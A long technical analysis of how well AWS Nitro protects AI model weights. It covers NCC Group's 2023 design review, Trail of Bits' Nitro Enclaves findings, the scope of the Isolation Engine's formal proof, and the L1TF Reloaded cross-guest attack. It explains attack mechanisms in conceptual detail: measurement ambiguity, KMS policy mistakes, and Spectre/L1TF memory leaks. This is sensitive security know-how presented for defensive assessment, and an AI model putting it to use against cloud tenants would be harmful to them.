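AWS engaged NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022, and the work continued into the first quarter of 2023. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes it as an architecture review that focused on specific claims about the Nitro APIs, the commands that AWS's operators use to manage Nitro servers. In the full report's German edition, Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, list seven claims that AWS makes:

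1. Employees have no way to log in to a host.
2. The administrative APIs can't reach customer content on a host.
3. Employees have no way to reach customer content on a server's own drives or on encrypted EBS volumes.
4. Employees have no way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every use of the administrative APIs requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every use of them.
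7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and employees can't put code on a host directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven, and they found no gaps in the design that would undermine them.

The reviewers' reasoning rests partly on limits to what operators can do. To issue a command, an operator needs a token, a short-lived digital pass for particular machines. Quotas cap how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. The rules about who may have which token go through the same peer review as the token service's code, so operators can't easily widen their own access in secret. Redford and Kuan compare a malicious operator's potential harm to that of a small hardware failure. For a model developer, that would mean losing some servers for a while but not losing the weights.

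Claim 7 is the most relevant to the threat of a malicious update. Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's procedures would stop even an operator or a Nitro developer from secretly adding unauthorised functions to the software. They add that incentives also discourage everyone with access from doing so. Incentives are a weak defence against an employee whom a foreign state has bribed or blackmailed, and Redford and Kuan don't discuss several employees working together. AWS had also blacked out parts of the document they read about its software distribution pipeline.

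The French edition of Redford and Kuan (2023), *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, gives no assurance about later departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is compelled to make them. A legal order to change the hypervisor would be one such departure.

### Interviews and documents, but no code or tests

NCC Group relied mainly on interviews and AWS's design documents. Its consultants interviewed several of the most senior engineers on the Nitro team, including the lead engineer. They used an AWS system to read five internal documents and took no copies. The most detailed document covered the controls against operator access, the trusted computing base and AWS's threat models. Others covered Nitro's original design goals, the format of the tokens, and the cryptographic keys that EC2's internal components use to establish trust in each other.

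This was far more than customers get to see. The document about keys may explain what AWS's public account leaves out about how KMS recognises a genuine Nitro server's key, but Redford and Kuan don't describe the mechanism.

The consultants did no hands-on testing and didn't examine any component's implementation in detail. They therefore decline to vouch that what AWS told them is accurate or that the implementation matches the design. They do report that AWS's monitoring of the administrative APIs works well in tests, but AWS's internal red team (employees who simulate attacks) ran those tests.

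NCC Group also excluded large parts of the system from its assessment:

- the services of the EC2 control plane in general
- the Nitro Hypervisor, and the firmware and software on the Nitro Cards
- the Nitro Cards themselves
- the physical environment and its security controls

Because the review excluded the hypervisor, it is not evidence that Nitro keeps tenants apart. None of the seven claims covers one guest reading another's memory, and all seven would remain true if that happened. For example, a hypervisor bug could let a malicious guest add an entry to its own stage-two page tables, map a page that belongs to its neighbour, and copy the weights stored there. No employee would have logged in, no administrative API would have touched customer content, and the host would still be running tested, signed software.

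The review supports AWS's claim about operator access only at the level of design. For example, a diagnostic command might be designed to return only error counts, but a coding mistake could add a few bytes of guest memory to each reply. The design documents would not show this mistake, and an interviewer would have no reason to ask about it.

Interviews are better for finding deliberate access, such as an emergency login that AWS keeps for difficult faults. Hiding one would have required several senior engineers to mislead the consultants consistently and the internal documents to match their story. The review is therefore decent evidence that, as of early 2023, AWS had not designed a way in for its staff.

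### How AWS has described the review since

AWS's early accounts included some of these limits. Liguori called the work an architecture review, quoted the words "as a matter of design", and pointed readers to the scope and method. But he wrote that the report "validates" seven statements about Nitro's "production hosts". Redford and Kuan had assessed whether the design supports those statements and had explicitly declined to confirm that the hosts match the design.

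In May 2023, AWS issued a statement headed "AWS Nitro System achieves independent third-party validation", which Global Security Mag reproduces. It quotes NCC Group as finding "no indication" that an employee can get access to a host, but AWS shortened the quotation with an ellipsis. In the German and French editions, the sentence that would fill the gap is about Nitro's architecture supporting the claim. Without that sentence, it sounds more like NCC Group inspected the hosts. The statement does say "by design" just before the quotation, so a careful reader could still work out what NCC Group had done.

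Later descriptions of the review are shorter and broader. On its current digital sovereignty page, AWS says that Nitro has "a strong physical and logical security boundary" and, in the next sentence, that NCC Group has "independently validated" Nitro's security design. The page doesn't mention that NCC Group excluded physical security, the hypervisor and the cards from its review.

In *Enabling AI sovereignty on AWS*, a post from May 2026, AWS reassures customers who train and run AI models on its accelerators that NCC Group "has validated the design of the Nitro System". The review was three years old by then and predated the Nitro Isolation Engine. Redford and Kuan had also warned that their findings applied only to the system as AWS presented it at the time.

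NCC Group did judge the design, and AWS doesn't claim that anyone tested the code, so "validated the design" is not false. But it is misleading, because a reader would naturally assume that a hypervisor's design includes how it separates guests. A developer could wrongly conclude that an outside firm had checked the isolation protecting its weights from other customers.

### What Trail of Bits found in Nitro Enclaves

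Trail of Bits experimented on a running system, which NCC Group had not done. In a series of posts that began with *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the firm studied the compartments that a customer can create inside its guest to hide secrets from its own administrators.

Trail of Bits assumes in its threat model that an attacker already controls the operating system of the parent, the guest that created the enclave. It also considers attackers who send malicious requests from the internet through the parent. It treats a compromise of any component inside the enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave. The hypervisor "is trusted", meaning the firm assumes that it has no exploitable bugs and that AWS isn't using it maliciously.

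Most of the weaknesses the posts describe are mistakes a customer could make. AWS's instructions for signing an enclave image had customers put their private signing key on an ordinary EC2 guest, where an intruder might steal it. Trail of Bits recommends signing on an offline machine instead. An enclave that accepts one connection at a time, with no time limit, lets a single user block everyone else. If the customer configures the enclave's clock badly, an attacker may be able to set it back and get the enclave to accept an expired certificate.

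Mistakes in key policies are easier to make and more serious for model weights. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) gives an example of a KMS policy with two entries. One gives full access to the "root" of the customer's account, and the other lets the enclave decrypt data only if its measurement is correct. The root entry also admits any other role in the account whose own settings grant it access to the key, though it seems to admit only the root user. A person with such a role could decrypt the data key for the weights without using the enclave. EC2 instance attestation also releases keys through KMS policies, so a developer serving a large model could probably make the same mistake.

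Trail of Bits also found oddities in AWS's part of the system. The main measurement of an enclave image, called PCR-0, covers the kernel $K$, the start-up command line $C$, and two archives of files, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The hypervisor joins them end to end and computes

$$\text{PCR-0} = H\big(0^{48} \,\|\, H(K \,\|\, C \,\|\, R_1 \,\|\, R_2)\big),$$

where $H$ is a standard fingerprint function, $\|$ means joining, and $0^{48}$ is 48 zero bytes. Nothing in the formula marks where one part ends and the next begins. If $R_1$ is "12" and $R_2$ is "34", an attacker can change them to "123" and "4". The joined text is "1234" either way, so PCR-0 stays the same for two different images. Trail of Bits didn't find a way to exploit this. It recommends checking two further measurements, one of which covers the second archive separately.

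### What Trail of Bits had to take on trust

The hypervisor's code for reading enclave images is closed source, and AWS has not published a specification of the format. The researchers therefore changed valid images one detail at a time and checked which ones would start. They found that the hypervisor rejects an image with a wrong checksum, tolerates some kinds of damage to the archives, and checks only the first signature if there are several. They also found that AWS's public tool for describing images works differently from the hypervisor and can report different measurements. Such experiments can find faults but can't rule out others.

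AWS supplies a ready-made start-up program and driver that go into every enclave, and publishes source code that it says produces them. When Trail of Bits built both from that source, their fingerprints didn't match those of the files AWS had installed on the guest. Small differences in a build can change a fingerprint, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. But customers have to investigate the differences to be sure, or else trust AWS's copies.

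The firm also couldn't determine how much information leaks through the level 3 cache. It read AWS's whitepaper as ruling out simultaneous sharing of that cache, but AWS's guidance on side channels accepts such sharing for smaller guests. Either way, an enclave may share the cache with its parent, which is the attacker in this threat model. As with ordinary guests, the remedy is to make the enclave large enough to take up a whole cache, which is expensive.

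Users must also trust KMS. Trail of Bits suspects that the encrypted connection from an enclave ends before it reaches the tamper-resistant hardware that holds the keys. If so, an AWS insider could in theory interfere with the traffic in between. Trail of Bits inferred this from outside AWS. Redford and Kuan, who saw internal documents, concluded that employees have no way to reach the keys that protect network traffic, but they don't list KMS among the things they assessed, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other.

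AWS support can also restore the default policy of a key whose owner has locked everyone out. This is sensible for most customers, but it means a developer can't make a key policy permanent, even by forbidding all changes to it.

### What a high-level evaluator would have examined

The evaluators of the INTEGRITY-178B separation kernel examined the code that kept its partitions apart, but neither firm could examine the corresponding code in Nitro.

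| | Redford and Kuan | Trail of Bits | INTEGRITY-178B's evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can AWS's staff reach customer data? | What can go wrong in a customer's enclave? | Does the kernel keep partitions apart? |
| Evidence | Interviews and internal design documents | Public documents, AWS's open-source tools and experiments | Formal models, design documents, source code and tests |
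| Isolation code | Outside the scope | Trusted, apart from experiments on how it reads images | Compared with the design and rebuilt from source |
| Attempts to break in | None | Altered enclave images | By the laboratory and then by the NSA |
| Leaks through shared hardware | None of the claims concerns them | Discussed, without measurements | Analysis of covert channels and their capacity |

A similar evaluation of Nitro would begin with a written claim that no guest can read or change another guest's memory. AWS would have to describe every way a guest can reach the hypervisor, including each privileged instruction the hypervisor handles, and show that the code matches the description. The laboratory would then attack the hypervisor from inside a guest. Nearly all of this work would cover parts that NCC Group excluded from its review.

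Vendors normally pay for Common Criteria evaluations, just as AWS paid NCC Group, but in those evaluations a government body licenses the laboratory and checks its work. AWS and NCC Group agreed on the scope of their review themselves, and nobody had the authority to require them to include the hypervisor.

A product evaluation also leaves out the hosting company's operators. INTEGRITY-178B's customers run the kernel themselves, so its evaluators had no reason to ask what such operators could do to it. A certificate for the Nitro Hypervisor alone would not cover this either, so a developer renting servers would still need something like NCC Group's review. AWS has promised to let outsiders inspect the proofs behind the Nitro Isolation Engine, which would bring independent review closer to the code that separates guests.

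### Later reviews and government accreditation

In 2025, AWS went back to NCC Group for a review of its Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many servers, and with EKS, AWS operates the part that issues the instructions. This was another architecture review of how the design keeps AWS employees away from customer content (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025). AWS lists claims similar to the earlier ones: administrative commands require authorisation and leave a record, and software arrives only through a trusted pipeline. The review adds nothing about the hypervisor underneath, but it is useful to a developer who manages its model servers with EKS, because someone who controls Kubernetes can often reach the programs it manages.

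Other recent assessments concern the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres and services for European customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig investigated it for the office that handles the Dutch government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS. CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026) reports that the firm thought the United States was unlikely to gain access to customer data, though it qualified this conclusion. The investigation covered only legal questions, not AWS's technical or organisational measures, so it isn't a second opinion on Nitro.

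That cloud has also earned certifications, including one against C5, the German government's catalogue of security requirements for cloud services. The heise online article *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* notes that these are Type 1 reports, in which auditors judge whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Either kind can show that a provider manages its staff's access rights and software changes sensibly, but such audits don't normally involve searching a hypervisor for bugs.

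When a government accredits a cloud for classified workloads, an official accepts the risk of running a particular system, in a particular place, for a particular class of data. The official may have classified test results and intelligence about attackers that no private customer will see. Accreditation is therefore real, though not conclusive, evidence that informed people, who would bear some of the consequences of a leak, found the overall risk acceptable.

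The overall risk of a classified cloud depends on much more than the hypervisor. Such a cloud typically has a closed network, guarded buildings, and staff and customers with security clearances. These measures can make a weakness in guest isolation tolerable because they keep strangers from renting virtual machines on the same hardware. Commercial regions are open to strangers, so security there depends much more on the hypervisor. An accreditation also doesn't show whether the assessors read the hypervisor's code or accepted the provider's description of it.

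If a provider cites an accreditation, the developer should ask which region and software version it covers, and whether anyone tried to break out of a guest virtual machine. If the answers are classified, the developer is relying on the government's judgement about a different environment and has little way to tell how much of it applies to its own servers.

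## What the proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine covers

On Graviton5 servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine replaces the isolation code that neither NCC Group nor Trail of Bits could examine. AWS has proved mathematically that parts of the engine behave as specified. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on M9g and M9gd virtual machines in four AWS regions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores*. It is always on.

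### Splitting the hypervisor in two

The Nitro Hypervisor has enforced isolation since 2017. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* lists business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features among the hypervisor's other jobs. The drivers are presumably not for peripherals, since the hypervisor has no peripheral drivers according to AWS's security whitepaper. Combining these jobs made the hypervisor hard to prove correct, and its designers hadn't planned for proofs. AWS therefore put the isolation logic into a new Rust component beneath the hypervisor.

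The engine controls the stage-two page tables, the contents of guests' processor registers and access to devices. The hypervisor still decides which guests to create, how much memory each one gets, when each one runs and when to move one to another server, but it no longer has the privileges to carry out these decisions itself. For anything that touches a guest's state, it has to send the engine one of a short list of requests, called hypercalls, and the engine checks every request before acting on it.

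This greatly reduces what an attacker gains by breaking out of a guest. In the older design, an attacker who took over the hypervisor might have been able to read the memory of every guest on the server. On a Graviton5 server, the same attacker can only send requests to the engine, and needs a second flaw, in the engine or the hardware, to reach anyone's data. They could still stop other guests or deny them processor time, which would cause an outage but not the theft of a model.

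Researchers at Columbia University had already built and verified a hypervisor with this kind of split. Their SeKVM modifies KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux, so that a trusted core of a few thousand lines protects guests' memory and registers, and the rest of Linux runs without access to them. Columbia Engineering (2021) called it the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Mulligan names SeKVM, seL4 and the academic kernel CertiKOS among the inspirations for AWS's work. AWS's claim, as Saidi puts it, that Nitro is the first formally verified cloud hypervisor therefore needs Amazon Science's qualification that it is the first in a commercial cloud.

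AWS calls the engine a separation kernel. Amazon Science credits Rushby with the idea and describes the engine as split off from the rest of Nitro. The name fits in one important way, because the engine enforces isolation without deciding what to isolate. It is a separation kernel for the memory and processor state within one server, but it doesn't hold the rules about which guests may exchange network traffic, so it doesn't control everything that leaves a guest.

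### The life of one page

Suppose a developer starts a guest called Black on a server already running another customer's guest, Red. The steps below outline how Black receives and gives up a page of memory, though the page numbers and exact checks are illustrative.

1. The Nitro Controller tells the hypervisor to start Black. The hypervisor picks real page 9,000 and requests that the engine map it as Black's page 4.
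2. The engine compares the request with its own records. Black must exist, and page 9,000 must not belong to Red, to any other guest or to the engine. If a check fails, the engine returns an error code and leaves everything as it was.
3. If the checks pass, the engine records Black as the owner and writes the entry in Black's stage-two table. The hypervisor can't read the page from then on, even though it chose the page.
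4. Black loads its data and runs. When Black needs something from the hypervisor, the engine keeps Black's registers private and passes on only what the hypervisor needs for the task.
5. Black shuts down, and the hypervisor requests the page back. The engine removes the entry, wipes the page and only then lets another guest have it.

An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could start their own guest and request a page that holds Red's model weights. The engine would refuse the request at step 2. The attacker also couldn't skip the wiping in step 5, because the hypervisor doesn't perform that step.

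All of this depends on the engine's code being correct. A missing check in step 2 would give the attacker what the split is meant to deny them.

### What AWS proved

AWS wrote a contract for each call that the proof covers. The contract has a precondition $P$, which describes the states in which the call may start, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes what the call must have done by the end. The proof establishes that, for every starting state $s$,

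$$P(s) \Rightarrow \text{the call terminates in some state } s' \text{ with } Q(s, s').$$

AWS calls this functional correctness. Amazon Science gives the example of a guest's virtual processor that requests to be switched on. A processor that can make a request must already be on, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Testers would probably try this case too, but the proof covers it for every combination of other guests, memory layouts and earlier requests in which it could arise.

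The same proof also establishes memory safety and termination. If a call could write past the end of a buffer, crash or loop forever from some starting state, it would violate the condition, and the proof would fail.

Integrity means that an operation on one guest can't alter another. Let $g_B(s)$ be Black's private state when the server is in state $s$. If an operation on a different guest takes the server from $s$ to $s'$, then

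$$g_B(s') = g_B(s).$$

Confidentiality is harder to state. Rushby's condition $B(X) = B(Y)$ compares one machine before and after Red does something. AWS instead compares two possible machines that hold different secrets. Write $s \sim t$ if an observer can't tell state $s$ from state $t$, and let the same operation take $s$ to $s'$ and $t$ to $t'$. The basic requirement is

$$s \sim t \Rightarrow s' \sim t'.$$

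Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Machine A holds (0, 0) and machine B holds (0, 1), with the public value first. An observer who can read only the public register can't tell them apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one is 1. A still holds (0, 0), but B now holds (1, 1). The observer can now tell the machines apart, so the program has leaked the private value even though the observer never had access to the private register.

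A useful guest has to disclose something, though. If one of Black's virtual processors asks to be switched off, the hypervisor has to know, or it will keep scheduling it. AWS's theorem therefore allows for permitted disclosures. Let $D(s)$ be what the operation may reveal in state $s$. One way to write the weaker condition is

$$s \sim t \ \text{ and } \ D(s) = D(t) \ \Rightarrow \ s' \sim t'.$$

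The observer may learn whatever is in $D$ and nothing else.

The theorem's value depends on what $D$ contains. If $D$ included all of a guest's registers every time the guest paused, the theorem could still be true, but an attacker in the hypervisor could collect encryption keys from the registers as the guest used them. AWS's launch posts describe the permitted disclosures only in general terms. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say that the theorem uses an "expansive definition" of the observer. This is encouraging, but a broad definition of the observer doesn't help much if the permitted disclosures are also broad.

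### From Rust code to a checked proof

AWS built the proof in Isabelle/HOL, the program that the seL4 team used. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that people construct these proofs interactively, with the routine steps partly automated. Only a limited part of Isabelle's code can create a theorem, so a bug in the automation should make a proof fail rather than produce a false theorem.

The engine's developers wrote it in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which version of a function to call only as it runs. AWS defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle's logic, so a proof can refer to a μRust program as a mathematical object.

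To prove a contract, Isabelle works backwards from the desired result to the least restrictive condition that guarantees it, called the weakest precondition. Suppose a line of code adds $x$ and $y$ and stores the sum in a byte, which can hold at most 255. The weakest precondition is

$$x + y \leq 255.$$

If the contract limits each number to 100, the sum can't exceed 200 and the proof succeeds. If the limit is 200 each, the proof fails, and the engineers have to add a check to the code or tighten the contract.

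AWS writes its contracts in separation logic, which is designed for programs that handle memory directly. In this logic, $P * R$ means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, one of which satisfies $P$ and the other $R$. If AWS proves that a call works using only the first part, then the call leaves the second part unchanged. A contract can therefore guarantee that everything else stays unchanged without listing it all, which would be infeasible on a server with many guests.

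The integrity and confidentiality results use a simpler model in which each hypercall is a single indivisible step. AWS connected this model to the detailed contracts through refinement, which means showing that the detailed version never does anything the simpler one doesn't allow.

Treating each call as a single step is a big simplification on a processor with 192 cores, because several cores may call the engine at the same time. The seL4 proofs avoid this problem by covering only one core. Mulligan reports that AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks and barriers, which make cores wait for each other, are correct. Treating a call as one step requires correct locks, but AWS also has to show that the engine always takes the right lock before it accesses shared data. Amazon Science left explaining how AWS reasons about concurrent code to a later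 post.

The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by June 2026. These numbers reflect the effort involved, but they don't measure the engine's security. Much of the total is specification, including a description of the Graviton5 architecture, and a longer specification gives a human reviewer more to check. AWS's launch posts call the engine's own code small but don't give its length.

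According to Amazon Science, Isabelle could check the whole proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop when the proof was about 250,000 lines long. AWS could in principle rerun the proof for every update, though its engineers would have to repair the proof whenever a change broke it. Saidi says that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features. It is unclear whether AWS holds back a release until the proof passes.

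### Which functions the proof covers

Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Six months later, Saidi wrote more cautiously that the verification covers the core lifecycle of a guest, meaning the calls that bring it up, run it and tear it down. Chong and colleagues use the phrase "all operations" as well, but they go on to list what the proof covers and what it will cover later:

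| Part of the engine | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Core calls for managing guests | Covered |
| Guest power management | Covered |
| Utility calls | Various calls covered |
| Handling of data, instruction and asynchronous aborts | A subset covered |
| Management of PCI devices | Still to come |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Still to come |

The page in the earlier example stays mostly within the covered part, because mapping memory is among the verified operations.

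Aborts are more exposed to attack. A data or instruction abort occurs when a guest tries to use an address that its page tables don't allow, and an asynchronous abort reports an error some time after the instruction that caused it. The processor then stops the guest and passes control to the engine. A malicious guest can trigger many of these aborts at moments it chooses, so the cases the proof doesn't cover are a natural place to look for bugs.

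The missing proof about PCI devices probably matters most for model weights. Direct memory access bypasses the processor's page tables, so the engine must also prevent an attacker in the hypervisor from, for example, assigning a virtual network card to their own guest while pointing it at Black's memory. If the code that prevents this has a bug, the card could copy the weights out even if every verified call works correctly. Every developer has to rely on this code, because weights reach a guest through a storage or network device.

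The virtual interrupt controller signals a guest when a device needs attention. A bug there could send a signal to the wrong guest or reveal when another guest is busy. Such a bug seems less likely to expose the weights directly, but the controller is complicated and guests use it constantly.

Other measures protect the unproved code. Rust prevents many memory errors at compile time, and AWS also tests the engine with automatically generated inputs and uses Kani, a tool that checks all of a Rust program's behaviour up to a set limit. The engine is also small enough for people to audit. This is good engineering by the standards of any hypervisor, but it is ordinary assurance, and customers have nothing stronger for device isolation until AWS extends the proof.

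Saidi's statement that isolation is mathematically assured "across all possible scenarios" is therefore too broad. Elsewhere in the post, he accurately limits the claim to sequences of events that the verification covers.

AWS has kept adding hardware since then, and PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) reports new Graviton5 machines from re:Invent in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes a keynote in which most security announcements were about controlling AI agents. Neither article is evidence that AWS has extended the proof, so the list in the conference abstract is still the safest guide to what the proof covers.

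### What the proof takes for granted

Saidi says the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to AWS's 2026 whitepaper on the engine for details. The launch posts don't explain how the proof treats start-up, the firmware on the Nitro Cards or timing. A developer should look for all five in the whitepaper, because each could undermine the protection of a model's weights.

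The compiler matters because the proof is about Rust source code, and the server executes Arm instructions. To save time, compilers routinely delete writes to memory that a program never reads again. A compiler may treat wiping a page before giving it away as such a write and delete it. Programmers know ways to prevent this, but a proof about the source can't show that they worked. The seL4 team solved this problem on some processors by extending its proof to the binary.

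The proof uses AWS's own model of the Graviton5 architecture, and any difference between the model and the chip could hide a flaw. Processors keep recently used address translations in a small cache. If the engine removed Black's page from the stage-two table but left the old translation in that cache, Black could still read the page after Red had received it. The proof would rule out this mistake only if the model included the cache. AWS designs the processor itself, so its engineers are better placed to model it correctly than the academics who modeled Intel's hardware for Muen. They also generated executable code from their specifications and used it for conformance testing, which can reveal mismatches but can't prove there are none.

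seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds two assumptions that apply equally to AWS, since both projects use Isabelle/HOL: that higher-order logic is consistent, and that the prover has checked this particular proof correctly. The seL4 team considers both very unlikely to be false. Its published list also warns that no proof can give absolute guarantees about the physical world.

A proof that each operation preserves isolation is useful only if the server starts in an isolated state. The Nitro Controller and the Nitro Security Chip have to make sure that the genuine engine loads and takes control before any guest runs, so both stay in the trusted computing base. AWS says in the abstract of its Confidential Compute Summit talk (2026) that it has used formal methods on Nitro since "day one", but its proofs cover only parts of the Controller.

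The engine also doesn't control the firmware on the cards. A flawless engine can confine a card to the right guest's memory, but it can't restrict what the card does with the data.

The theorem probably does not cover timing at all. Its model treats every call as one indivisible step and has no obvious place to record how long the step takes or what it leaves in a cache. Smaller guests may share the level 3 cache, which InfoQ puts at 192 megabytes on Graviton5. AWS relies on dedicated cores to defend against side channels, which is sensible but separate from the proof. Transient execution attacks also exploit behaviour that an architectural model normally leaves out.

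The proof also doesn't cover attacks by AWS itself. Unlike the hardware behind confidential guests, the engine can't protect a guest from malicious software that AWS has signed, including an altered version of the engine. InfoQ calls the verified boundary a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud's virtual machines offer, which is reasonable if it refers to attacks by other customers.

### Who has checked the specification

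Isabelle can confirm that the code matches its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification is right. If the specification for shutting down a guest required the engine to wipe the guest's memory but not its saved registers, the proof would succeed even if the engine left the registers unwiped. The next guest might then receive part of an encryption key.

AWS's team is unusually well qualified to avoid such mistakes. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is among Chong's co-authors. But the team is still checking its own work, and a customer's interests may differ from AWS's on some of the judgements in the specification, such as which disclosures to permit.

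InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the implementation and its proofs. At the launch in June, Saidi wrote that AWS plans to make both available to third parties for inspection. There is no public sign yet that this has happened, although Amazon Science already credits the engine with giving customers "unprecedented visibility" into how isolation works.

AWS has released some of the material. In 2025, it published AutoCorrode, the library that contains the definition of μRust and the proof automation. Outsiders can now check the language definition for errors that could undermine everything built on it. AWS also taught a three-hour tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, where attendees worked through exercises based on examples from the engine. But outsiders can't repeat the full proof or read the complete specification from a few examples.

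Wilson's slides from June 2026 list the engine's whitepaper, which AWS wrote, under "Independent Validation of Our Claims" and describe it as open for public review. The only outside assessment on the same slide is NCC Group's 2023 review, which excluded the hypervisor.

seL4's code and proofs are both public, so anyone can download and check them. Outsiders have also had much longer to find mistakes in seL4 than in AWS's engine. According to Amazon Science, seL4's developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts of its code, which is some reason to expect that the verified parts of AWS's engine will hold up too. AWS's confidentiality proof goes further than seL4's in one respect that matters for a cloud, which is that it covers a system that creates and destroys guests.

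The formal proofs of INTEGRITY-178B didn't cover its code, so AWS's proof is stronger technical evidence for the calls that AWS has verified. But outsiders evaluated the whole of INTEGRITY-178B, and AWS hasn't published a similar evaluation of the engine.

If AWS keeps its promise, reviewers should start with the permitted disclosures and the code for PCI devices, since a mistake in either could expose weights without contradicting any theorem. They would also need a way to build the engine from source and compare the result with the version AWS ships. Even then, customers couldn't use AWS's instance attestation to find out which version of the engine a particular server was running.

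## What attacks on cloud hypervisors have shown

Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham tried to read one Nitro guest's memory from another, which neither NCC Group nor Trail of Bits attempted. They ran the same attack, which they call L1TF Reloaded, on Google Cloud, allowing an unusually direct comparison of the two designs. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, reports that the attack recovered a web server's private key from a neighbouring guest on Google's servers. On AWS, the researchers could read some of the host's own data but no guest's.

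### How two old flaws combine

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is a 2018 flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. A guest controls its own page tables and can mark an entry in them as invalid. Affected processors correctly block memory access through that entry, but first they briefly treat the address in it as a real physical address, skip the stage-two tables, and look for the data in the core's level 1 data cache. If the data is there, the guest can recover it from traces left by the cancelled instruction.

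The complete software fix is to turn off the hardware's second set of page tables, which would make guests far too slow. Providers instead try to keep other customers' data out of the cache by emptying it before a guest resumes and using core scheduling to stop different customers from using a core's two threads at the same time. A gap remains because the hypervisor can run on one thread while a guest runs on the other. Linux's documentation called it debatable whether anyone could exploit this in practice. Closing the gap would require pausing the guest's other thread whenever the hypervisor runs, which would also slow guests considerably.

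During these moments, the hypervisor normally handles mostly the guest's own records, which are of little interest to an attacker. An attacker can use a "half-Spectre" code pattern to make it load something valuable.

Programs constantly check that a position lies within a list before reading from it. A processor may guess that the check will pass and read ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor briefly loads data from outside the list. In a full Spectre attack, a further instruction turns that data into a trace the attacker can measure. The half-Spectre pattern lacks that instruction, so developers considered it harmless. VUSec, the security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, notes that such patterns are still very common. In 2020, Google tried to remove all the ones it could find from KVM, but Hertogh and colleagues found another.

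In L1TF Reloaded, the attacker's guest uses both threads of its core. One thread sends a request that makes the hypervisor execute the half-Spectre pattern, which loads memory of the attacker's choice into the cache. The other thread uses L1TF to read the cache before the hypervisor empties it.

Giving each guest its own cores, as AWS does, doesn't prevent this. The attacker doesn't need to share a core with the victim, only with the hypervisor, as every guest does.

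### The same attack on two clouds

Hertogh and colleagues rented C5 servers from AWS and N1 servers from Google through ordinary customer accounts. Both companies gave permission and free credits, but neither told the researchers anything about its hypervisor or defences. To protect real customers, the researchers rented whole servers and attacked only their own guests. AWS and Google confirmed that these servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones.

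Each victim guest ran Nginx, a common web server, with a private key that would let a thief impersonate the site. The attacker had to find the victim among the programs on the host, then Nginx inside the victim, and then the key in Nginx's memory.

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs of the attack recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. The other three failed at the first stage, a search for a starting point in the server's memory. This search took about three quarters of the average run and could last from half an hour to three days.

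The researchers then added three guests that put heavy loads on the caches, disks and network, while an outside machine contacted the web server 100 times a second. All ten runs under these conditions succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average, so noise from other customers is a poor defence.

| | Google Cloud, N1 | AWS Nitro, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes read correctly at about one byte per second | Roughly 50% | Roughly 95% |
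| Discover other guests on the server | Yes | Yes |
| List the programs inside a victim guest | Yes | No |
| Recover the web server's private key | 25 of 28 runs; 10 of 10 with heavy noise | No |
| Alarm from the provider's monitoring | None | None |

The attack was less accurate against Google because of a defence that Google hasn't made public. It still worked because the researchers checked their results at each stage and went back when something didn't fit.

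The researchers placed both guests themselves, so they did not have to overcome the obstacle that Honig and Porter had relied on, getting onto the same server as the victim. But Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues say in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) that they had already done this in earlier work on Cloud Run, a Google service for running small programs.

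### Why unmapping worked and patches didn't

Even a speculative read can load only memory that the hypervisor's page tables map. Ordinary Linux maps all of the server's physical memory, including every guest's, and Google's host kernel did the same. AWS leaves guest memory out of this map. On AWS, the attacker could still make the hypervisor speculatively read almost any address, but couldn't load the victim's data because it wasn't mapped.

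Google was already emptying the cache and using core scheduling, had searched KVM for dangerous patterns, and had its undisclosed extra measure. Each of these defences made one step of an attack harder, but together they still failed. A hypervisor that has no map of guest memory is protected even if its developers have missed a half-Spectre pattern. AWS's hypervisor did contain the same pattern as public KVM.

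Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) sent their *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* to AWS and Google in May, with a fix for the code pattern their attack had used. Linux adopted the fix, and AWS and Google deployed it. But the researchers warned that removing such patterns "provides zero security guarantees", because developers keep adding new ones and nobody can reliably find them all.

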